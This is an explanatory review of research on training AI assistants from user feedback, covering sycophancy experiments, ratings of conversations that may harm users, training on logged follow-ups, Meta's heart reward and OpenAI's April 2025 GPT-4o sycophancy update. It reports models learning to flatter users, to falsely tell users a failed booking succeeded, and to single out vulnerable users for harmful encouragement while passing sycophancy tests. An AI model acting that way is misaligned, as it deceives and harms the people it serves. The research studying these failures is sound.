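Response rates can also shift as a product improves. Sharma and colleagues point out that when a model makes fewer basic mistakes, complaints about those mistakes disappear from the feedback. Other kinds of conversation then make up a larger share of rated conversations, even if they have not become more common.

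### Finding the careless users

When ChatGPT shows a user two answers to choose between, OpenAI gets a comparison from someone who knows why they asked the question and may know more about the subject than a paid rater. But users don't have to read both answers. A company can test paid raters by giving them questions it knows the answers to, or by repeating a question later, but it can't easily do either with users.

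Cai and Li propose a way to detect careless users from their choices alone. The company generates one answer with a stronger model and the other with a weaker one. A careful user should pick the stronger model's answer more often, while someone who clicks at random will pick it half the time. In their model,

P(user picks the stronger model's answer) = ½ + η × (μ − ½)

where μ is the probability that people would prefer the stronger model's answer, and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 for random clicking to 1 for full attention. If μ is 0.74, a fully attentive user picks the stronger model about 37 times in 50, and a random clicker about 25 times.

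The company can estimate μ by having experts label a few dozen pairs. An algorithm then starts with a guess at how attentiveness varies across the whole population, uses it to estimate how attentive each user probably is, revises the guess to fit those estimates, and repeats. The algorithm does not use the content of the questions and answers. The company then discards the choices of the least attentive users and trains on the rest.

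Cai and Li tested this on 400 simulated users who made 50 choices each, with a reward model making the attentive choices and a coin toss the careless ones. An assistant trained on all the choices beat its untrained version in 58% to 67% of comparisons, depending on the data. Removing the least attentive fifth of users raised these figures by one to six points. The filter did not help when both answers in a choice came from the same model, because careful and careless users both split their choices evenly. A company using the method must therefore show people some answers that it expects to be worse.

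Real users would be harder to sort into attentive and careless. Few may make 50 choices, and a user who makes only five at random has about a 19% chance of picking the stronger model at least four times. The method also assumes that careless users choose at random. Someone who always picks the longer answer without reading it would seem attentive if the stronger model also wrote more.

Careful users can also be mistaken for careless ones. A fully attentive user whose questions give the stronger model only a slight advantage (μ = 0.6) picks that model 60% of the time, as does a user with an attentiveness of 0.2 whose questions the stronger model always answers better. The main experiments avoid this problem by assuming μ is the same for everyone. Where that assumption fails, Cai and Li suggest grouping users by the kind of question they ask.

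### Why attentive users may reward agreement

Even a user who reads every word may reward harmful behavior such as sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 participants on how people respond to sycophancy.

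In the experiment closest to real use, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. One version of the chatbot endorsed what the participant had done, and the other disapproved. The table shows how the endorsing version changed the average answer on a seven-point scale.

| Measure | Effect of the endorsing version |
|---|---|
| Quality of the responses | +0.46 |
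| Trust in the chatbot's ability | +0.43 |
| Trust in its integrity | +0.45 |
| Intention to use it again | +0.61 |
| Belief that one was in the right | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −0.49 |

The version that people rated more highly also left them more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise or make amends. Self-selection can't explain this, because the researchers asked all participants for ratings.

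The other two experiments are relevant to paid raters. Participants imagined themselves in a dilemma taken from a Reddit forum, where other people had judged the person to be in the wrong. They read one reply and rated it more highly if it took their side. Imagining being the user was enough to produce this preference. In its 2022 instructions, OpenAI told contractors to settle borderline cases by asking which answer they would rather receive. Raters who follow such a rule may introduce a bias that they could have avoided by judging as outsiders.

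Cheng and colleagues compared endorsing replies with disapproving ones. They did not include neutral replies, partly because people tended to read them as approval. The experiments therefore show that people prefer agreement to criticism, but not that they prefer it to balanced advice. The researchers also measured whether participants intended to return, not whether they did. All the participants lived in the United States, and people elsewhere may respond differently.

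### Ratings of conversations that may harm the user

Sharma and colleagues looked for a similar pattern in the ratings of real Claude users. They studied what they call disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation will distort a user's picture of reality, replace the user's moral judgement, or lead the user to act against their own values. In some conversations, Claude confirmed users' suspicions that they were the victims of a conspiracy. In others, users asked for the exact wording of messages to a partner and apparently sent what Claude wrote.

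Such conversations are rare. In a sample of 1.5 million from December 2025, 0.076% had a severe risk of distorted beliefs. The researchers also studied more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Claude models classified each of the three risks in each conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds received a thumbs-up more often than the average rated conversation.

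Some conversations contained signs that the harm had already happened. Among these, approval was well below average when users had acted against their own values or judgement, and these users often expressed regret, with phrases such as "it wasn't me". Approval was above average when users had come to believe something false, presumably because they didn't know it was false.

This evidence comes from people with real problems, which the experiments on sycophancy could only approximate, but it is weaker evidence of cause. As the invented case above shows, if equally satisfied users are more likely to click after an emotional conversation than after a routine one, emotional conversations will have a higher approval rate without being better liked. Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern in every subject area, so a mixture of subjects is less likely to explain it, but this kind of selection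 still could. They also can't tell how the same users would have rated a more cautious answer.

The classification adds some uncertainty. More than 95% of Claude's labels fell within one level of a human's label, but the scale had only four levels, so Claude could still have often confused "mild" with "moderate", and the researchers' cutoff was between those two. Such errors would probably make a difference in approval look smaller rather than create one, unless the classifier was more likely to flag conversations in which the user sounded pleased.

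### What to ask each group

Users can best judge whether an answer served its purpose, especially when they find out quickly. A user who follows a dead link or runs faulty code learns something that a rater could learn only by doing the same. Users also ask questions that researchers would not have thought to write, and far more of them than a company could pay people to invent.

Paid raters are better placed than users to apply one standard to many answers, to check facts that a user cannot, and to consider people outside the conversation, such as the other party in a quarrel. These advantages depend on how the company organises the work. Anthropic's paid workers in 2022 were carefully chosen, but they still preferred replies with dead links because checking links was not part of their job.

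A reward model that combines several aims may not favour everything that users rate highly. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each, and used the reward model to pick the best from increasingly large selections. If the model favoured disempowering answers, their share of the picks should have risen as the selections grew, but it hardly rose or fell. The reward model did not show the strong preference for disempowering answers that users' thumbs-up ratings might suggest, but it did not discourage them either.

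Raters and users usually judge an answer before they know what came of it. A rater never learns whether the user sent the message, and the user typically rates the answer before sending it. The low approval from users who expressed regret suggests that a later rating could differ from an immediate one. To measure the difference, researchers could collect three judgements of the same answer: the user's at the time, an outside rater's, and the user's again after acting on it. They would have to follow up with people who don't return on their own, since those who come back to complain are another self-selected group.

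## Experiments that train on logged user conversations

Few users click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, but many write another message, which often shows what they thought of the last answer. Someone who asks the same question again probably didn't get what they wanted. Several teams have tried to turn these follow-ups into training data. Unlike a paid rater's judgement, a follow-up comes from the person who needed the answer, who may also explain what was wrong.

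### How to find feedback in a conversation

Usually a language model reads the conversation and labels the user's follow-up messages. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) uses five labels and ignores messages that fit none of them, such as a new question.

| Label | Example |
|---|---|
| Rephrasing | "Actually, I wanted..." |
| Correction | "No, I said Tuesday, not Thursday" |
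| Complaint without a correction | "That is incorrect" |
| Request for clarification | "Are you sure?" |
| Praise | "Great, thanks" |

These methods assume that users who comment on an answer are, on average, trying to get a better one. *UPSHIFT* (2026), a paper on a method for personalising assistants, notes that a follow-up may instead move the task forward, and that the user's goal may change. In practice, such follow-ups are hard to tell from feedback. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who asked what wearing a hood means in an imagined world, then asked how different social classes there see it. The paper counts the second question as feedback on the first answer, but a satisfied user might have asked it too.

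In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) tested automatic labelling against their own annotations of every follow-up message in 109 conversations. They agreed with one another fairly well (κ = 0.60 with all the labels). GPT-4o mini found 36% of the messages they had marked as feedback, and 61% of the messages it flagged were feedback. Its accuracy was 42% when it only had to separate feedback from other messages, but 55% when it also had to separate praise from criticism. Merging the praise and criticism labels can't make a set of answers less accurate, so these figures are only a rough guide. Newer models may label messages better.

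### WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M

Most of this research uses two public logs. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous models. WildChat comes from a free chatbot whose users agreed to share their conversations in return for access. Liu and colleagues describe the LMSYS users as mainly testing models, with short conversations and many odd or ill-defined requests. WildChat's users more often had everyday tasks and wrote longer, more complicated instructions. More than half of the LMSYS conversations were with Vicuna-13B, a small open model, while WildChat's users talked to OpenAI's GPT models from 2023.

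Estimates of how common feedback is depend on the sample and the definition. In Liu and colleagues' 34 annotated WildChat conversations, over 90% of follow-ups contained feedback. Jin and colleagues had GPT-4o classify messages across WildChat, and by their figures only about 45% of follow-ups were praise or another attempt at the same request. The smaller sample contained unusually long conversations, and long conversations contain a lot of feedback, perhaps because people who get what they want stop writing. That would also explain why praise made up only 1.25% of all user messages.

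Praise is also an unreliable sign of a good answer. Liu and colleagues scored 6,000 user messages for toxicity with an automatic tool and found that, in both logs, the messages that led to praised answers were slightly more toxic than random ones. In the examples they read, users tended to praise the model for not refusing improper requests. In LMSYS, many users praised the model to encourage it while trying to get round its safety training. The size of the difference is uncertain, because only about a quarter of the messages that GPT-4o mini labelled as praise in the annotated conversations really were praise.

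### Gains on short questions, losses on long ones

Liu and colleagues therefore focused on criticism. They took 20,000 conversations in which a user had criticised an answer and had GPT-4o mini write a better one, using the original answer and the criticism. For comparison, GPT-4o mini also answered the same requests from scratch, along with 20,000 randomly chosen ones. They then trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, to imitate each set of answers.

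They tested the resulting models on MT-Bench, which has 80 mostly short questions, and on 500 of the longer and more detailed requests in WildBench. GPT-4 scored the answers. The table shows the results for WildChat data.

| Training data | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Random requests, answered from scratch | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
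| Criticised requests, answered from scratch | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Criticised requests, answered using the criticism | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Of the three training sets, the one that used the criticism produced the best scores on MT-Bench but the worst on WildBench, where Vicuna did worse than with no training. Results with LMSYS data followed the same pattern, except that the criticism didn't help Mistral on MT-Bench either. Random requests were enough to produce most of Mistral's improvement, so most of it came from imitating a stronger model.

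Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench's requests are already clear about what the user wants. A model trained on criticism learns to guess at unstated wishes, which may make it follow clear instructions less closely. They also tried a simpler method that rewards answers followed by praise and penalises those followed by criticism. This lowered Vicuna's WildBench score from 26.0 to 24.3 with WildChat data and to 21.3 with LMSYS data.

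### Is the judge at fault?

Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that the feedback is useful but automatic judges fail to detect the improvement it produces. They collected 1,000 examples of real criticism from public chat logs. A large model (Gemini 3 Flash) and a small one (Qwen3-8B) each revised the criticised answers twice, once with the user's feedback and once without. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, checked whether each revision had fixed the problem. In a separate test, it compared the two revisions without seeing the feedback.

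| Result with real feedback | Large model | Small model |
|---|---|---|
| Problem fixed, with feedback | 89% | 53% |
| Problem fixed, without feedback | 70% | 26% |
| Judge preferred the feedback-based revision, all cases | 33% | 35% |
| Judge preferred it when only that revision fixed the problem | 34% | 54% |

The comparisons in the top two rows favour feedback by design, because one revision was written to meet a request, the other was written without it, and the check was whether the request had been met. The result shows that models can act on feedback, but not that the revised answer is better overall.

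It is also uncertain which revisions fixed the problem. When people checked 63 of the real cases, their agreement with the automatic checker was low (κ = 0.24). Kappa can be low partly because most cases fall into one category, but the 34% and 54% still depend on the checker having picked out the right cases, so some of the judge's apparent mistakes may be the checker's.

An experiment with planted errors provides better support. The researchers had a model make one small change to a good answer, such as reversing a condition so that an installation went ahead only for non-administrators. A model-written message then pointed out the error. People agreed well with the checker in this experiment (κ = 0.81). Feedback raised the large model's success rate from 86% to 96%, and the small model's from under half to about 80%. Feedback consisting only of the word "wrong" also helped a little.

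When only the feedback-based revision had removed the planted error, the judge preferred that revision 55% of the time for the large model and 81% for the small one. Yet when the error was the only difference between two answers, the judge preferred the original to the damaged version in 97% to 99% of pairs. It could evidently recognise most of these errors, but when comparing two full revisions it often gave more weight to other differences, such as tone and formatting.

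Automatic judges therefore undervalue some corrections, and Liu and colleagues relied on such judges throughout. But Don-Yehiya and colleagues did not train a model on feedback, so they did not show that Liu and colleagues' training worked better than the scores suggest.

### Feedback that applies to one person

Part of the disagreement may come from the difference between fixing an answer for one user and changing a model for everybody. A user who asks for a pasta recipe may later add that it should be vegan. The revised recipe suits that user, but a model trained to give it in response to the original request would give vegan recipes to everyone who asks for pasta. Don-Yehiya and colleagues removed such cases using a model, which classified only 48% of the real feedback as relevant to other people asking the same question. A human reviewer considered 86% of its decisions correct. Liu and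 colleagues trained on criticism without such a filter.

The method in *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) splits each message into parts and sorts them into requirements that any good answer had to meet, optional refinements, and material that gives no reliable guidance. In feedback drawn from WildChat, the shares were about 19%, 43% and 38%. Only the requirements change how the model normally answers. A second component learns when an optional refinement would suit a new request. When the researchers let both requirements and refinements change the normal answers, the model's win rate fell from 66.4% to 64.6% on AlpacaEval, a test in which a judge model compares its answers with a reference model's. Scores on two other tests also fell by about two points.

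In the same study, Li, Pan and colleagues called feedback fully usable if it concerned the answer, identified a problem, and was specific enough to act on. Simulated users gave such feedback in 97% of tasks and real users in 50%. When the researchers matched the kinds of task, the figures were 97% and 54%. A method that learns well from simulated criticism may therefore have only about half as much usable feedback to learn from in a real log.

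Li, Pan and colleagues' method followed that pattern. After training on simulated feedback, Qwen3-8B's average score on new tasks from the same collection rose from 49.2 to 55.9. After training on real feedback, a different model, Ministral3-14B, improved its win rate on unseen WildChat requests by only about one point. The two scores measure different things, but the researchers suggest that scarce usable feedback may partly explain the smaller gain.

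### Training on rewritten answers

Jin and colleagues, mostly at Meta, report much larger gains from WildChat with a method they call reinforcement learning from human interaction, or RLHI. Both of its versions start by having a model summarise each user's preferences from past conversations in up to five points.

In the first version, the assistant rewrites an answer using the user's follow-up, and training makes the rewrite more likely relative to the original. The second version needs no follow-up. The assistant writes 64 answers to a request, a reward model scores them based on the user's profile, and training favours the highest-scoring answer over the lowest-scoring one.

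The researchers trained Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested it on later conversations from 100 WildChat users. They gave OpenAI's o3 a profile of each user and had it judge whether that user would prefer the trained model's answer to ChatGPT's original one.

| Training | Win rate for WildChat users | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5% | 20.9% |
| Answers rewritten from scratch | 46.3% | 34.7% |
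| Answers rewritten using follow-ups | 52.0% | 35.2% |
| Reward model without user profiles | 47.9% | 77.0% |
| Reward model with user profiles | 51.3% | 77.9% |

Rewriting with follow-ups raised the win rate by 19.5 points, but rewriting from scratch accounted for 13.8 of them, so users' feedback added at most about six points. On AlpacaEval, which isn't tailored to a particular user, the feedback added half a point. User profiles made a similarly small difference to the second version.

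Ten people also compared answers and preferred the two RLHI models to the untrained one in 73% and 74% of cases. They did not compare RLHI with the versions trained without feedback or profiles, and they judged answers to other people's questions. The study therefore supports the training procedure as a whole but does not show that follow-ups caused the improvement.

The gains also depended on filtering. With all the rewrites, the first version improved the win rate for WildChat users by only 2.5 points. The filter kept a rewrite only if an existing reward model scored it at least as high as the original and it passed several other checks. With the filter, the improvement was 23.4 points when the model could also see the user's profile. The reward model's scores thus did much to determine what counted as an improvement.

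Jin and colleagues may have made the feedback noisier by replacing ChatGPT's answers in the log with new ones from Llama, which they did to avoid training on OpenAI's outputs. Users' follow-ups then served as criticism of answers the users had never seen. For example, a complaint that ChatGPT's essay was too short would be misleading if Llama's essay was long enough.

Jin and colleagues also tested the first version on maths, using simulated users who pointed out the first wrong step in a solution without correcting it. Average accuracy on four reasoning tests rose from 26.5% to 31.8%. They compared the result only with the untrained model, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from the simulated comments and how much from practice on maths problems.

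### Learning from hindsight

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, need neither labels, rewritten answers nor a reward model. Their method, a form of self-distillation, asks how likely the model would have been to write each word of an answer if it had known what the user would say next. The score for a word (strictly a token, which may be part of a word) is

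log(probability with the follow-up / probability without it)

Training makes words with positive scores more likely and words with negative scores less likely. Suppose a user asks for a yes-or-no answer, the model replies "YES, water is wet", and the user objects that they wanted only yes or no. If the word "water" had a probability of 0.6 before the objection and 0.06 after it, its score is log(0.06/0.6), or about −2.3, and the model learns to stop after "YES". An unrelated follow-up, such as an arithmetic question, hardly changes the probabilities, so the model learns almost nothing from it.

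The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 14,000 conversations from WildFeedback, the roughly 3% of WildChat that another team had selected because users seemed to be giving feedback. They then repeated the training with 14,000 random WildChat conversations.

| Test | Before training | Selected conversations | Random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
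| Arena-Hard, maths and code | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

Training on conversations that contain feedback produced small gains on every test, but most of these gains shrank to less than a point when the conversations contained no feedback. Among the other models, Qwen3-4B gained eight points on AlpacaEval but lost about one on maths and code, and two versions of Olmo3-7B mostly improved by less than two points.

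These tests compare the trained model with the untrained one. Kleine Buening and colleagues also trained a copy of Qwen3-4B to imitate the logged answers, and its AlpacaEval score fell from 37.9 to 18.9. This rules out simple imitation as the source of the gains, but not other side effects of the training. A stricter control would be to shuffle the follow-ups among conversations, as Kreutzer and colleagues did with eBay's star ratings.

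Li, Pan and colleagues tested self-distillation as a baseline for their own method and found little benefit. With simulated feedback, it raised Qwen3-8B's average score from 49.2 to 49.6 and lowered Ministral3-14B's from 49.8 to 48.7. However, developers have less reason to tune a rival's method than their own, and the tests were different.

Kleine Buening and colleagues report their most striking results with simulated users. After 50 exchanges with a user who liked short, casual answers, Qwen3-4B beat its untrained version in over 85% of comparisons. When the user's preference reversed after 250 exchanges, the model soon adapted. This suggests that the method could keep up with changing intentions, but the simulated user followed a written preference and responded to every answer, whereas real users change their minds gradually and may not say so. The model that played the user also judged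 the results.

### When thanks do not mean success

In most of these experiments, a model trains once on a fixed log. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) instead studied small models that learn every night from the day's work, so one night's mistakes can affect the next day's work. Kongsilp ran 127 "lives" lasting from 14 days to a year. Most used WebShop, a simulated shop in which the model must find and buy the product that a user describes. Before training, the model scored about 13 out of 100, mainly because it rarely completed a purchase.

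Each night, a judge chose which attempts the model should learn from. Some judges had access to the true result, while others were the model itself or a separate program that read the user's reaction.

| Who chose the lessons | Score after 14 days | Later |
|---|---|---|
| A judge that knew the true result | About 63 | About 62 on day 60 |
| The model itself, after hearing the user | 19 | About the same as the reaction readers on day 60 |
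| A program that scored users' reactions | Two lives at 55 and 57, three near 0 | Not continued |
| A program that first asked whether the reaction was a clear verdict | Four lives at 53–60, one at 0 | Four lives at 9–22 on day 60, one at 0 |

The three lives in the third row collapsed after the first night. In each, the program had scored one to three polite farewells as successes. In one case, the model failed to buy a user's shoes, the user thanked it warmly for trying and left, and the program gave the attempt the maximum score. The final program avoided nearly all such mistakes, but it accepted only about two lessons a day. Its four good lives slowly declined even though at least 90% of those lessons were correct, and Kongsilp could not explain why.

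Across 97 of the 14-day lives, final scores were lower when failed attempts made up a larger share of the lessons (ρ = −0.81). This correlation is partly circular, because a model that has stopped succeeding has only failures to learn from. The first night gives a fairer comparison, since all the lives began at about the same level. In seven of the 20 lives guided by reaction readers, the model learned from a failure that night, and six of those lives ended at 3 or below. Of the other 13, only one ended below 28, and in that one the model had never learned anything.

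Even reading users' reactions perfectly fails if users don't know the result. In a second test, based on the customer-service benchmark τ²-bench, simulated customers couldn't see whether the agent had changed their booking correctly. They sincerely thanked it even when it had failed, and these failures made up 80% of the lessons. The larger model's success rate fell from 23% to 4% in 30 days. The rate still fell to 13% when the model learned only from true successes. Most of those successes came from one kind of task, and the model got worse at the others.

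All these users were simulated, and simulated customers tend to be more polite than real ones, so Kongsilp may have overstated how often people would thank an agent that failed. But real people also mistake failures for successes, and participants in the τ-bench study did so in most of the failed conversations. The models were also tiny by current standards, and in WebShop they learned little more than to press the button that completes a purchase. A larger model with subtler skills might not collapse so quickly.

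### Users who are easy to manipulate

An assistant trained on user approval can learn to get it by deceiving users. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* by training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one task, the assistant tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. Users disliked hearing about the error and couldn't see it, so the assistant learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded.

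In another task, users discussed personal problems such as the temptation to take drugs. The researchers made some users gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and these users approved when it encouraged harmful behaviour. Even when only 2% of users were like this, the chatbot learned to recognise them from background information the researchers supplied about each user. It encouraged harmful behaviour in these users and gave everyone else appropriate advice. Its scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity did not change.

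Two remedies worked only in part. Adding ordinary safety data did little to stop the harmful encouragement, even when it made up three-quarters of the training examples. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the assistant from lying about bookings, but the assistant then learned to talk users out of booking at all.

Williams and colleagues chose how the vulnerable users would respond, so the experiment shows how training on this kind of approval affects a model, but not how common such users are. Cheng and colleagues, in experiments, and Sharma and colleagues, in a study of Claude users, have since found some evidence that real people approve of answers that may harm them. Neither group trained a model on those ratings to see whether the model would single people out.

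Learning from follow-up messages instead of thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings doesn't remove the risk, because users can also encourage bad behaviour in words, as some did when they praised LMSYS models for breaking their rules. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that self-distillation cannot by itself distinguish harmless feedback from an attempt to steer the model towards unsafe behaviour. They suggest adding principles to the prompt used to interpret the follow-up, but Williams and colleagues' experience with filtering suggests that a model might learn subtler ways to please users.

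### How far old logs predict live use

A log contains no follow-up from people who leave after one answer. About 6,000 of WildFeedback's 20,000 conversations ended that way, so Kleine Buening and colleagues couldn't use them. Some of those users had what they wanted and others had given up, and a method that learns from follow-ups treats them alike. Thumbs ratings have a different gap, because people choose whether to click, but in both cases the feedback comes from an unrepresentative part of the audience.

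The logged follow-ups also respond to the answers of 2023 models. A current assistant makes fewer of the mistakes those users complained about and may make others that aren't in the log. If it gives a different answer, nobody knows what the user would have said next. Jin and colleagues replaced the old answers but kept the users' reactions to them. Kleine Buening and colleagues kept both, so they trained a new model on reactions to answers it might never have given. Neither approach can be used to measure how people would respond to the trained model.

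Jin and colleagues expect users to give more feedback once they know that an assistant learns from them, and predict major gains from a deployed model that keeps learning from its conversations. Some of the extra feedback would probably be unhelpful, judging by BlenderBot 3's hostile visitors, and in Kongsilp's simulations continued learning often ended in collapse.

Old logs are still useful for finding faults before release. Researchers used them to identify the difference between short and detailed requests, the low share of usable feedback and the need for filtering, without exposing the public to an untested model. Training on logs can also produce improvements that people notice. Participants in Suh and colleagues' study preferred an assistant trained with a simulator that had been trained on WildChat. But the gains from follow-ups in these experiments were judged mainly by other models.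 To measure the benefit in use, researchers would have to give new users either a model trained on real follow-ups or one trained on the same follow-ups in shuffled order, and check whether the users' problems were solved.

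## Products trained on their users' reactions

A company that runs an assistant can release a retrained model, observe how people react to it, and train again on those reactions, which researchers with only old logs can't do. It can also run an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to the old or the new version and compares the outcomes. Since 2025, several companies have described products that learn from users' reactions, and most of the evidence comes from the developers' own accounts.

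### Hearts as a reward

Users of Meta's AI chatbot can press and hold a reply to add a heart. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta turned these hearts into a reward. About 0.1% of replies received a heart, compared with a 4% response rate for BlenderBot 3, but the product had enough users to supply 100,000 examples.

The researchers chose hearts over thumbs partly because hearts better predicted whether new users stayed. Users who hearted a ten-percentage-point larger share of replies on their first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. This is only a correlation, and people who give more hearts may have liked the product more to begin with.

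A reward model then learned to estimate the probability that a reply would receive a heart, given up to ten turns of the conversation. The researchers checked it against ten earlier versions of the assistant. Its average score for each version's replies to a fixed set of prompts correlated with the change in hearts Meta had seen in A/B tests (r = 0.95). However, Meta hadn't trained any of those versions to win hearts, so the correlation could weaken once an assistant starts to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

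Han and colleagues trained three assistants that differed only in the weight their reward gave to hearts (0, 0.1 or 0.3). All three were also rewarded for helpfulness (weight 0.7) and safety (0.3). They randomly assigned users to one of the three and collected at least a million prompts for each assistant.

| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
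| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe replies in a safety test | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.7% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% gain is a rise from 100 hearts per 100,000 replies to about 128. The smaller gain is less certain (p = 0.034), and the calculation probably understates the uncertainty because it treats every prompt as independent, although one person may have sent many.

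A Bradley-Terry score has no natural zero, so the percentages Han and colleagues give for the loss of helpfulness, 4% and 16%, mean little. The formula gives a better sense of the size: if β is 1, a drop of 0.25 means people would prefer the heart-trained assistant's reply about 44% of the time.

The word "bye" became more common because people often add a heart at the end of a conversation. In the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely to have a heart as the average reply. With the highest weight on hearts, the assistant sometimes ended conversations for no reason, and it said goodbye turn after turn to a user typing gibberish. Both heart-trained assistants also asked roughly half as many follow-up questions.

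The added goodbyes can explain little of the 28% gain in hearts. Even if a "bye" doubles a reply's chance of getting a heart, adding one to another 2% of replies raises the number of hearts by only about 2%. A more cheerful tone probably mattered more, since the largest gains came in role play, relationship support and companionship. The reward model was also poor at distinguishing true replies from false ones, so training on it did little to reward accuracy.

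Another team at Meta decided that reactions of this kind were unsuitable as a direct reward. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Users rarely gave a thumbs-up to a clarifying question but did react to the final answer, so a model that predicted thumbs-up scored long answers above questions. Users also tended to react at the end of a chat, when flattery is common. The team therefore based its main reward on comparisons made by trained annotators. It used predictions of thumbs-up, and of whether the user would continue chatting, only to help select training examples.

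Seven of the team's eight releases between August 2024 and April 2025 increased engagement in week-long A/B tests. The exception was version 12, with which the amount of use fell by 2.9% among people who used the characters at all. A reward model based on users' conversations scored it above its predecessor 70.7% of the time, but one based on internal test conversations did so only 43.7% of the time. Nie and colleagues concluded that the assistant had overfitted to the first reward model, and they now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning sign.

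### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known failure was an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week later, explains how the company trained and approved the update.

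OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, and their relative weights affect how the models behave. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and made other changes, including to how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

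This can happen even if the primary signal doesn't change. Suppose a flattering answer scores one point lower than a frank one on the primary signal and two points higher on thumbs ratings. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, flattery lowers the combined score by 0.7 points (−0.9 + 0.2). With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, it raises the score by 0.2 points (−0.6 + 0.8), so training starts to encourage flattery.

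OpenAI's early assessment is that each of the combined changes may have contributed. It thinks user feedback probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases. It did not publish results for a version without the thumbs signal, so outsiders can't tell how much of the problem that signal caused.

The update generally did well in OpenAI's offline tests of skills such as maths, coding and chat, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. None of its pre-release tests specifically measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision.

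Some OpenAI staff may have warned specifically about sycophancy. For *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, an investigation for *The New York Times*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees. Four said that users in the A/B test preferred a version of ChatGPT known internally as HH and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to validate people and keep them talking, and three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. OpenAI says that its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. In both accounts, people who talked to the model noticed a problem that the A/B test had missed.

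Users began complaining almost at once. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had described "the last couple of" updates as too sycophantic, and the restored version, from late March, was one of them. The rollback therefore undid only the latest increase in sycophancy.

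### What OpenAI has said since

OpenAI said in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. In the fuller account in May, it promised to block releases over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to the release process, rely more on hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a new version early.

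By August, OpenAI had "changed how we use feedback" and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness, according to its *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025). The company did not explain what it had changed, but said it tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. Returning takes more commitment than clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but HH had also done well on daily returns.

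The same measure can count against a safer model. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025. It was less validating, and some users complained that they had lost a friend. In October, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* introduced new tests for emotional reliance. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the head of ChatGPT told staff that same month that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

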